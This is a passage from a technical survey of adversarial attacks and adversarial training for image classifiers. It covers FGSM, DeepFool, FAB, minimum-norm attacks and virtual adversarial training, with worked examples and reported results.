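An ℓ1 step changes a single number, which in a greyscale image is a single pixel. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) found MNIST digits that a network with 99.09% accuracy misclassified after one such change. A colour pixel has three numbers, so to attack one pixel, Balda and colleagues divide the coordinates into groups and allow every number in one group to change by up to ε. The best group has the largest sum of |g_i|, and the attacker moves each number in it by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. A pixel with gradients (1.5,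 1.5, 1.5) is thus a better target than one with (3, 0, 0), although the second contains the largest single entry.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labeled here as y = +1 and y = −1. Its score is s = wᵀx + b and its loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)). The loss depends on the input only through ys and rises as ys falls, so the worst perturbation lowers ys the most. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, this perturbation is η = −εy·sign(w), which lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −yw times a positive number, so FGSM takes exactly this step.

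The linear approximation gives the exact step but only an estimate of the resulting loss, because the loss is curved. If ys is 2 and the attack lowers it by 3, the estimated loss rises from 0.13 to 0.48, but the actual loss rises to 1.31.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation pattern, which is the signs of the weights, had no visible connection to either digit.

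Since the worst perturbation has a formula, so does adversarial training. It minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))).

The version Goodfellow and colleagues published also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1. Huang and colleagues derive the general form, in which the dual norm ‖w‖_q replaces ‖w‖₁, and show that the training problem remains convex. They also show that adversarial training can fix a known weakness of logistic regression. When a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, ordinary training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the weights without limit. If the gap between the classes is narrower than 2ε, the perturbed classes overlap and the best weights are finite.

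The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay applies however well the model performs, but in adversarial training the term sits inside the logarithm, so it matters less for examples that the model classifies with a large margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, in maxout networks, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, while weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025 and left the training error above 5%.

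The dual norm also determines which linear classifier is the most robust. An input's ℓp distance from the decision boundary is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that, for linearly separable data, the classifier that withstands the largest ℓp perturbations is the one with the smallest ‖w‖_q that satisfies y_i(wᵀx_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. For ℓ2, this is the classic linear SVM.

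With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model, because each wrong class c has its own best direction, sign(w_c − w_y), and the loss gradient combines them.

### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a range of models with a single FGSM step:

| Model | Data and ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
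| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of a pixel's 255 steps, so the argument from 8-bit precision can't justify it. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it instead by noting that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images, whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared with the modern 8/255.

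The results counted against two proposed explanations of adversarial examples. One was that they come from each network's random quirks, which averaging should cancel out, but examples made for just one of twelve networks gave the averaged group an error rate of 87.9%. The other was that classifiers are vulnerable because they don't learn what digits look like, but the generative model, which does learn this, was vulnerable too. Only the RBF network did better, with a lower error rate and a sharp drop in confidence when it was wrong. Its lower error may be partly due to a weak attack, since an RBF gradient can nearly vanish, as it did in the 2013 evasion experiments.

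Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 along the sign direction by varying ε. A maxout network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of values. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny isolated pockets, and that a perturbation needs only to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough. If different networks learn similar weights, the same perturbation should fool several of them.

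To test this account of transfer, they gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to softmax regression and an RBF network, both simpler models. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference supports the idea that the maxout network partly resembles a linear classifier, although many of its mistakes do not fit that pattern. Later measurements and proofs tested the linear explanation more directly.

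### Training on the sign step

FGSM was cheap enough to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step, recomputing the step as the weights changed:

½L(x) + ½L(x + ε·sign(∇L(x))).

The maxout network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Networks trained with random sign noise or uniform noise of the same maximum size still had error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively. Such noise barely changes the score on average, so it rarely makes an example harder to classify.

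The 17.9% error rate comes from the same kind of one-step attack that the network was trained on, so it is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made for the new one.

Training on the attack also improved accuracy on clean digits. The original network's test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had a test error of 1.14% after ordinary training. With adversarial training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs, which matched the best result then known for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

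### The attack as a gradient penalty

In November 2015, three groups independently generalised this kind of training. Lyu and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to solve the linearised problem for every p-norm. Huang and colleagues derived the steps for the three usual norms from the dual norm. Shaham and colleagues started from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that hold up under the worst data in a given set. All three groups trained against the worst perturbation within a norm limit, which they approximated with a single linearised step.

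The approximation also shows what the training does to the network. Since the best step raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇L(x)‖_q, training against it is approximately the same as minimising

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q.

The added term penalises a steep loss around the training examples. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit corresponds to a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and an attack with an ℓ1 limit corresponds to a penalty on its largest entry. This correspondence is only as accurate as the linear approximation, because the loss at the perturbed input also depends on curvature.

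The two methods also differ in computation. Minimising the penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), researchers had found this derivative difficult to compute and had used layer-by-layer approximations. The paper gives an efficient algorithm similar to backpropagation. Training on perturbed inputs avoids the problem by treating the perturbation as fixed during each weight update. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out for FGSM, the update then doesn't account for how the attack will change in response. Differentiating through the FGSM perturbation wouldn't help, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere.

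The choice of norm was less clear. Lyu and colleagues favoured ℓ2, because penalising the gradient's ℓ1 norm affects some directions more than others, and penalising only its largest entry leaves the other entries unconstrained. Their convolutional network for MNIST had a test error of 0.39% with ℓ2 steps, 0.41% with ℓ∞ steps and 0.45% with neither. The difference between the two norms is two images in 10,000, too small to show which is better. Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only against Gaussian noise, which seldom points along the gradient.

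Shaham and colleagues got their best results with ℓ∞ steps. They collected images that an ordinary network misclassified after a single step, 1,203 from MNIST and 1,712 from CIFAR-10, and tested networks trained with each norm on them:

| Training step | MNIST, clean | MNIST, altered | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
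| ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Shaham and colleagues made the altered images to fool the ordinary network, so these figures measure resistance to transferred perturbations. When they ran FGSM on each network separately, the retrained networks also did better than the ordinary one.

Huang and colleagues generated new adversarial examples for each network they tested. On MNIST, LeNet's accuracy against their strongest one-step attack was 50.1% after ordinary training, 90.4% with Goodfellow and colleagues' method and 96.3% with Huang and colleagues' method. The test may have favoured the latter because it limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, and their training also used ℓ2 steps.

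### When one step fails at every size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues objected early on to using FGSM to measure robustness because, on some datasets, it could not fool a network on every image, even at very large ε. They therefore compared attacks at the smallest ε that caused errors on 90% of the images. For LeNet on MNIST, the average perturbation at that ε had as large a Euclidean norm as the image itself.

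A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a perturbation η changes the margin to

m(η) = 1 − η + η² + η³.

At η = 0 the slope is −1, so a gradient step to lower the margin increases η. No step in that direction brings the margin below 0.81. The prediction changes in the other direction, once η drops below about −1.84. With many inputs, FGSM similarly moves along a single straight line from the clean input, and that line may not pass through any region where the prediction changes.

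Comparing perturbations by Euclidean length puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because its sign step is designed for an ℓ∞ limit and is inefficient under the Euclidean norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' timings for LeNet on MNIST, FGSM took 20 milliseconds per image, more than 200 times as fast as Szegedy and colleagues' search.

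## 2015 onward: the smallest perturbation by repeated linearisation

FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation in advance, so it changes some images more than necessary and others too little. The minimum-norm problem (b) avoids this by fitting the size to each image. Many attacks on real networks repeatedly apply its closed-form solution for a linear margin, or a close variant of it.

### The smallest step for a linear margin

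Suppose the margin at the clean input is m, and a perturbation η changes it by ηᵀg. The attacker solves

minimise ‖η‖_p subject to m + ηᵀg ≤ 0.

By Hölder's inequality, a step of size s lowers the margin by at most s‖g‖_q. Lowering it by m therefore takes a step of size m/‖g‖_q or more. The best fixed-budget step, reversed and scaled to this size, attains the bound:

η = −m·sign(g) ⊙ |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q.

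It ends exactly on the decision boundary, so the attacker has to go very slightly further to change the prediction. For g = (4, −2, 1) and a margin of 0.7, the formula gives:

| Norm | Smallest step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.133, 0.067, −0.033) | 0.153 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.175, 0, 0) | 0.175 |

Balda and colleagues print the formula with the exponent q−1 in the denominator. The correct exponent is q, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use. With q−1, the step has size m regardless of the gradient, which is seven times too large in the ℓ∞ example.

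### When the linear problem has no solution

The same inequality shows when a budget is too small. The linearised margin can't fall below m − ε‖g‖_q, so the linearised problem has no solution if ε‖g‖_q < m. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, for example, the margin of 0.7 can fall by at most 0.56. Balda and colleagues prove this rule and suggest the average of m/‖g‖_q over a test set as a measure of robustness. Computing it takes only one margin gradient per image.

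The rule guarantees nothing for a curved network, whose margin may become steeper away from the clean input. Take a margin that depends on a single number:

m(η) = 1 − η − 2η².

The slope at η = 0 is −1, so the rule excludes every budget below 1, but the margin reaches zero at η = 0.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turn the ratio into a real guarantee by using the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood. Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. The argument has three steps:

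1. On the straight line from x to x+η, the change in the score gap f_c − f_j is the integral of ηᵀ∇(f_c − f_j).
2. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ‖η‖_p times the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient on that line.
3. If ‖η‖_p ≤ R, the line stays inside the ball of radius R around x. The largest dual norm in the ball, G_j(R), is therefore a safe replacement for the largest one on the line.

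The prediction can't change as long as

‖η‖_p < min( R, min_{j≠c} (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) ).

Every R gives a valid guarantee, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest one. In the example, G(R) = 1 + 4R, and the best R guarantees that the prediction won't change for perturbations of size up to 0.39, while the true limit is 0.5. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals the true distance.

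Bounding G_j(R) is the hard part. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds under the ℓ2 norm for classifiers with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel and for networks with one hidden layer. For the networks, their local guarantees were on average 1.4 to 8 times as large as guarantees based on a gradient bound over the whole input space, depending on the data and the training method. The calculation requires much more computation with each added layer, and they left tight guarantees for deep networks as an open problem.

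Hein and Andriushchenko also solved the linear problem with the pixel range included. Under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can clip the perturbed image, but clipping a minimum-norm step may leave the margin positive. Suppose the first input in the earlier example is 0.05 and cannot go below zero. After clipping, the ℓ∞ step of 0.1 lowers the margin by only 0.5 instead of 0.7. The correct solution moves the first input by 0.05 and the other two by 0.167 each. They find such solutions by sorting the coordinates, mainly by how soon each one reaches its limit, which takes time proportional to d log d.

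### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the closed-form step repeatedly in their 2015 attack, DeepFool. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the clean image. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. At the current point, compute the score gap f_c − f_k and its gradient for every other class k.
2. Divide each gap by the dual norm of its gradient. The result is the estimated distance to the boundary with class k.
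3. Take the closed-form step to the nearest of these linearised boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the prediction changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the runner-up trails the top class by 1 and the gradient of that gap has a norm of 2, while a third class trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 8. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so the third class is the better target, but an attack that follows only the gradient of the margin would target the runner-up.

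The loop is closely related to Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With a single variable, Newton's method follows the tangent line to its zero and repeats from there. With d variables, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool moves to the closest one. For two classes, this is called the normal flow method. The steps may approach the boundary without crossing it, so the attack needs the extra 2% at the end.

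An example with two inputs shows both the speed and the weakness of the method. A two-class model predicts by the sign of

f(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 2,

and the attack starts from (2, 1). The value there is 3 and the gradient is (4, 1), so the first step is −(3/17)·(4, 1). The next two steps use the gradients at the new points:

| Step | Point | f | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 |
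| 1 | (1.294, 0.824) | 0.498 | 0.728 |
| 2 | (1.127, 0.759) | 0.028 | 0.906 |
| 3 | (1.116, 0.754) | 0.0001 | 0.917 |

After three steps the point is almost on the boundary, and the 2% overshoot carries it across, at a distance of 0.936 from the starting point. The nearest boundary point is (1.165, 0.642), at a distance of 0.908. DeepFool misses it because each step is the shortest from the current point, not from the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and don't claim that it finds the smallest perturbation.

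### How much smaller the perturbations became

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the Euclidean length of each perturbation by that of its image. They compared the averages with those of FGSM and the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
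| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not reported |

The times are per image, on a laptop for the first two networks and on a graphics card for GoogLeNet. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, and it matched or slightly improved on the L-BFGS search in a small fraction of the time.

The gap between DeepFool and FGSM, a factor of 25 on GoogLeNet, overstates the benefit of repeated linearisation, partly because the Euclidean norm puts the sign step at a disadvantage. FGSM also used the same ε for every image, whereas DeepFool fitted the perturbation size to each one. When both attacks were measured in ℓ∞, the relative perturbations for LeNet on MNIST were 0.10 with DeepFool and 0.26 with FGSM. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, they were 0.008 and 0.024, respectively.

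A poor estimate of the smallest perturbation can also mislead researchers about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The improvement looked larger when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool. The FGSM measurements also did not show a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data.

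### Changing as few pixels as possible

The closed-form ℓ1 step changes a single number, but a real image often needs more changes, partly because each pixel soon reaches the limit of its range. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) greedily chooses which pixels to change. According to Matyasko and Chau (2021) in *PDPGD*, it uses the gradients of the class scores to find the pair of pixels that matters most for a chosen target class, changes that pair, and repeats until it finds an adversarial example.

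JSMA needs a separate run for each target class. Matyasko and Chau ran it for every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but computational limits restricted them to the second-highest-scoring class on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A later attack, SparseFool, uses DeepFool to estimate the local shape of the boundary and then solves the ℓ1 problem for that estimate within the pixel range. It is fast, but it often produces much larger perturbations than necessary.

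### FAB: staying close to the original image

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, carries on and tries to shrink the perturbation. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Linearise the class boundaries at the current point and choose the nearest one, as in DeepFool.
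2. Project both the current point and the original image onto this linearised boundary. FAB uses Hein and Andriushchenko's exact solution, so both projections respect the pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, and slightly beyond the boundary.
4. If the new point fools the classifier, record it and move 10% of the way back towards the original image before continuing.

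After the last iteration, a short search on the line between the best adversarial example and the original image removes any remaining slack.

Projecting the original image corrects the drift in the two-input example. After DeepFool's first step, the attacker can linearise f at (1.294, 0.824) and project the starting point (2, 1) onto the resulting line, which gives (1.159, 0.675). Linearising f there and projecting (2, 1) again gives (1.166, 0.640), which is 0.908 from the start and almost exactly the nearest boundary point.

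FAB doesn't rely on this projection alone, because the linear approximation is accurate only near the current point and the original image may be far away. The original image's projection gets a weight of a/(a+b), where a is the current point's distance from the linearised boundary and b is the original image's distance from it. Croce and Hein cap this weight at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, at five budgets for each model and norm. The table gives the average robust accuracy in per cent, and a lower value means a stronger attack:

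| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8 | 56.1 | – |
| SparseFool | – | – | 64.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 45.1 | – |
| Elastic-net attack | – | – | 35.8 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5 | 35.6 | 29.5 |

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks minimise a penalised objective, as the L-BFGS search does. FAB's lead over PGD in ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes partly from one MNIST model adversarially trained in ℓ∞, because its gradients give PGD poor search directions in those norms. Without those cases, FAB still had the best averages for most measures. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but weaker in ℓ1.

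FAB can also save time, since one run covers every budget. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took about 12,100 seconds, compared with 31,900 seconds for PGD in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 at five budgets. FAB needs a gradient for each class, so it becomes slow when there are many. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one likely wrong class per run.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number changes neither its predictions nor FAB's steps, because the number cancels in the ratio of score gap to gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss does depend on the scale of the scores, and it can round to zero when they are large. Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where PGD on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the scores by a million and gave PGD a better step size,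 accuracy fell to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

### Adjusting the limit during the search

The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016, like the L-BFGS search, runs a full optimisation for each penalty weight. In Matyasko and Chau's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack used nine weights with 10,000 iterations each. Several later attacks avoid these repeated runs by adjusting the norm limit or the penalty after every step.

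*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced the DDN attack, which takes gradient steps and projects each result onto an ℓ2 ball around the original image. The ball shrinks when the current point fools the classifier and grows when it doesn't. DDN's perturbations were comparable to those of the best ℓ2 attacks of the time, but it needed far fewer iterations. It also won the untargeted track of a 2018 competition, but attackers there couldn't see the target model and had to rely on transfer or queries, so the win doesn't directly test how small its white-box perturbations are.

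*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) extended this approach to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. Each iteration adjusts the limit ε and searches for the most confidently misclassified point within it. FMN ran faster and found smaller perturbations than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and its ℓ2 results were about as good as the best available. *HO-FMN* (2024) automated the choice of FMN's settings.

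Matyasko and Chau adjust the penalty weight instead of the limit. They treat the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation r to lower

‖r‖ + λ·log(1 + exp(m(x+r))),

where m is the margin. The other changes the weight λ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, λ rises and the search concentrates on lowering the margin. Once the image fools the network, λ falls and the search concentrates on shrinking the perturbation. Both players move at every iteration, so the attack doesn't have to start again for each weight.

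Their basic version, PDGD, uses the gradient of the whole objective. This is awkward for norms with corners, such as ℓ1, and impossible for ℓ0, which has no useful gradient. Their second version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the margin term alone and then applies a formula that shrinks the perturbation in the chosen norm:

- **ℓ1:** move every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. With an amount of 0.08, (0.30, −0.05, 0.10) becomes (0.22, 0, 0.02).
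- **ℓ0:** set every entry below a threshold to zero and leave the rest alone. With a threshold of 0.08, the same perturbation becomes (0.30, 0, 0.10).
- **ℓ∞:** cut the largest entries down to a common maximum.

Matyasko and Chau ran their attacks for 500 iterations per start, with each iteration taking about as much computation as one iteration of PGD. They report better results than earlier attacks in all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

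### The strongest minimum-norm attacks in 2026

Scionis and colleagues compared the newer attacks in July 2026 and added their own, APGD_min. It adapts APGD, an automatically tuned form of PGD, to the minimum-norm problem. The attack first estimates the distance to the boundary from the dual norm of the gradient, using the closed-form formula that DeepFool applied at every step. It takes that distance as its initial limit on the perturbation's size, then corrects the limit as FMN does, shrinking it after a success and expanding it after a failure.

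No single attack was best for every image, so Scionis and colleagues built a combination for each norm. Starting from nothing, they repeatedly gave more computation to the attack that offered the largest improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With a total of 12,000 queries per image, the computation went to these attacks:

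| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, for ℓ0 only | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| APGD_min | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDGD or PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 6,100 | 3,500 |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, for ℓ1 and ℓ2 | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |

ALMA is another attack that adjusts its penalty as it runs. The procedure never selected DDN, although it was available for ℓ2. These numbers are not a direct ranking of the attacks, because an attack that finds its best perturbation quickly needs few queries. In ℓ1, for example, the procedure selected FMN with only 300 queries. Much of the remaining computation went to random restarts and to runs targeting particular wrong classes, which suggests that the starting point and direction of the search still affect the result.

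Scionis and colleagues evaluated the combinations by comparing their robustness curves with the curve obtained from the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool had found for each image. A score of 100% means that the two curves coincide. On the 13 test models, tripling the computation from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average score from 97.8% to 98.9% in ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% in ℓ2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% in ℓ∞. The combinations therefore nearly matched the pool's best results, but how close those results are to the true smallest perturbations remains unknown, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients and may miss the same adversarial examples.

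## 2015–2018: when the gradient at the clean input is exactly zero

FGSM and DeepFool take their first step from the gradient at the clean input. That gradient can be exactly zero even when small perturbations would do a lot of damage. This happens when the attacker measures damage as the distance between the model's output on the perturbed input and its output on the clean one. The distance is never negative and is zero when there is no perturbation, so the clean input is a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero.

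Attackers often use this measure because they have no correct answer to compare with. An attacker targeting the colourisation networks that Balda and colleagues studied, for example, generally doesn't know the true colours. Researchers who train classifiers on unlabelled images have the same problem. Others choose the measure because they want a model whose output stays the same when its input changes slightly.

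A gradient of exactly zero has no direction, so FGSM leaves every coordinate unchanged and the formula for the ℓ2 step divides zero by zero. In the flat regions that stopped gradient descent in 2013, the gradient was very small but could still have a useful direction.

### Squared error and KL divergence

Suppose the model outputs a list of numbers f(x), such as the pixels of a coloured photograph, and the correct output is y. After a perturbation η, the squared error is

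L(η) = ‖y − f(x+η)‖₂².

Let J be the Jacobian of f at x. This matrix has one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. By the chain rule, the gradient at η = 0 is

∇L(0) = −2Jᵀ(y − f(x)).

If the attacker knows y and the model's output is slightly wrong, this gradient is usually not zero, and following it increases the error. Balda and colleagues assume that the model is accurate and replace the unknown y with f(x). This makes the term in brackets zero, so the gradient is also zero, however sensitive the model is.

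For classifiers, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and perturbed probabilities:

D(η) = Σ_c p_c(x) log( p_c(x) / p_c(x+η) ).

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Its gradient is

∇D(η) = −Σ_c ( p_c(x) / p_c(x+η) ) ∇p_c(x+η).

At η = 0 every ratio equals 1, so the expression reduces to minus the sum of the gradients of the probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

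The same gradient equals Jᵀ(p(x+η) − p(x)), where J is now the Jacobian of the class scores at x+η. For the cross-entropy loss with the correct label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others replaces p(x). Softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, so the gradient FGSM uses is normally nonzero.

### Maximising the change in the output

If the slope is zero, the attacker can use the curvature. Linearising the model's outputs instead of the loss gives f(x+η) ≈ f(x) + Jη, so the squared error with y = f(x) is about ‖Jη‖₂². The attacker then has to solve

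maximise ‖Jη‖₂ subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

The difficulty of this problem depends on the norm:

- **ℓ2:** The best direction is the one that J stretches most, which is its top right singular vector v. It is also the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. Both εv and −εv are solutions, and each changes the output by ε times J's largest singular value.
- **ℓ1:** The attacker spends the whole budget on one input, the one whose column in J has the greatest Euclidean length.
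- **ℓ∞:** Some best perturbation moves every input up or down by exactly ε, but there are 2^d combinations of signs to choose from. This is the NP-hard case.

For the ℓ∞ problem, Balda and colleagues used a greedy method instead of semidefinite programming, a known approximation whose running time grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs. The greedy method sorts the columns of J from longest to shortest and gives the first a plus sign. It then gives each later column whichever sign makes it point in roughly the same direction as the running total.

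The greedy method is fast but may not find the best signs. For example, suppose a model with three inputs and two outputs has a Jacobian with columns (6, 0), (1, 5) and (4, −3), and ε = 1. The greedy method gives all three columns a plus sign, for a total of (11, 2) and an output change of 11.2. Giving the second column a minus sign instead produces a total of (9, −8) and an output change of 12.0.

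The difficulty of the problem also depends on how the attacker measures the change in the output. Roth and colleagues list the standard cases. If the attacker maximizes the largest change to any single output, even the ℓ∞ problem is easy. Each output is a separate linear problem with a closed-form solution, and the attacker picks the output that changes most, which corresponds to the row of J with the largest sum of absolute values. If the attacker maximizes the sum of absolute changes to the outputs, the problem is NP-hard for ℓ2 perturbations as well.

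Another practical drawback of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions is that their direct form requires the whole Jacobian J. For a network that turns one 680 × 480 colour image into another, J has almost a trillion entries.

### A random shift as one round of power iteration

The attacker can avoid storing J by computing the gradient at a nearby point. At a small random shift η̃, the gradient of the squared error with y = f(x) is approximately

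∇L(η̃) ≈ 2JᵀJη̃.

This is generally not zero, and backpropagation delivers it in one backward pass. The attacker can then apply the usual closed-form step to it.

Under an ℓ2 limit, that step is the vector JᵀJη̃ scaled to length ε. Multiplying a random vector by a matrix and rescaling the result is one round of power iteration, a standard method for finding the top eigenvector. Each round multiplies the component along each right singular vector of J by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate.

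For example, let J = diag(3, 1), which triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged. The best direction is (1, 0), and a random shift along (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction. Multiplying the shift by JᵀJ = diag(9, 1) gives (5.4, 0.8), or (0.989, 0.147) when scaled to length 1. One gradient therefore raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.989, and the change in the output per unit of perturbation from 1.97 to 2.97, where the maximum is 3.

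A random direction in a large input space starts much further from the direction that J stretches most. With 3,072 inputs, its cosine with any particular direction is typically about 0.018. If J stretches one direction by 3 and all the others by 1, the first round raises the cosine with that direction only to 0.16, and it takes three rounds to reach 0.997.

Classifiers are an easier case. For the KL divergence, the matrix of second derivatives at the clean input is

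H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where p is the list of class probabilities. With K classes it has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. For ten classes, one multiplication by H therefore removes all but nine of the shift's 3,072 components. With two classes only one component remains, so a single round finds the best direction for the quadratic approximation, apart from its sign.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the corresponding iteration replaces η with ε·sign(JᵀJη), and it can get stuck. In the example with three columns, starting from (1, 1, 1) gives JᵀJη = (66, 21, 38). All the signs are positive, so the iteration stays at (1, 1, 1) and never reaches the better perturbation (1, −1, 1). A different random start might reach it.

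Roth and colleagues prove a general version of this connection for an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the distance between the clean and perturbed scores and projects the result back into the budget. If the scores are linear throughout the allowed region and the step size grows without limit, the attack becomes a power method for J. Consistent with this, adversarial perturbations in their experiments on CIFAR-10 networks lined up strongly with the top singular vectors of the Jacobian and less with the others.

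### Virtual adversarial training

The first well-known method to deal with the zero gradient was a training method. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to use adversarial perturbations on unlabelled data. They looked for the perturbation r that most changes the model's current prediction:

maximise D(r) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

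The method is called virtual adversarial training (VAT) because the model's own prediction serves as a virtual label. Training minimises the usual loss on the labelled examples plus the average of this worst-case KL divergence over all examples, labelled or not.

Since the first derivative of D is zero at r = 0, they approximate D(r) by ½rᵀHr and look for the top eigenvector of H by power iteration. They never compute H itself. For a unit vector d and a small number ξ, the change in the gradient between 0 and ξd, divided by ξ, is approximately Hd. The gradient at 0 is known to be zero, so the method needs only one gradient per round:

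1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd.
3. Scale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
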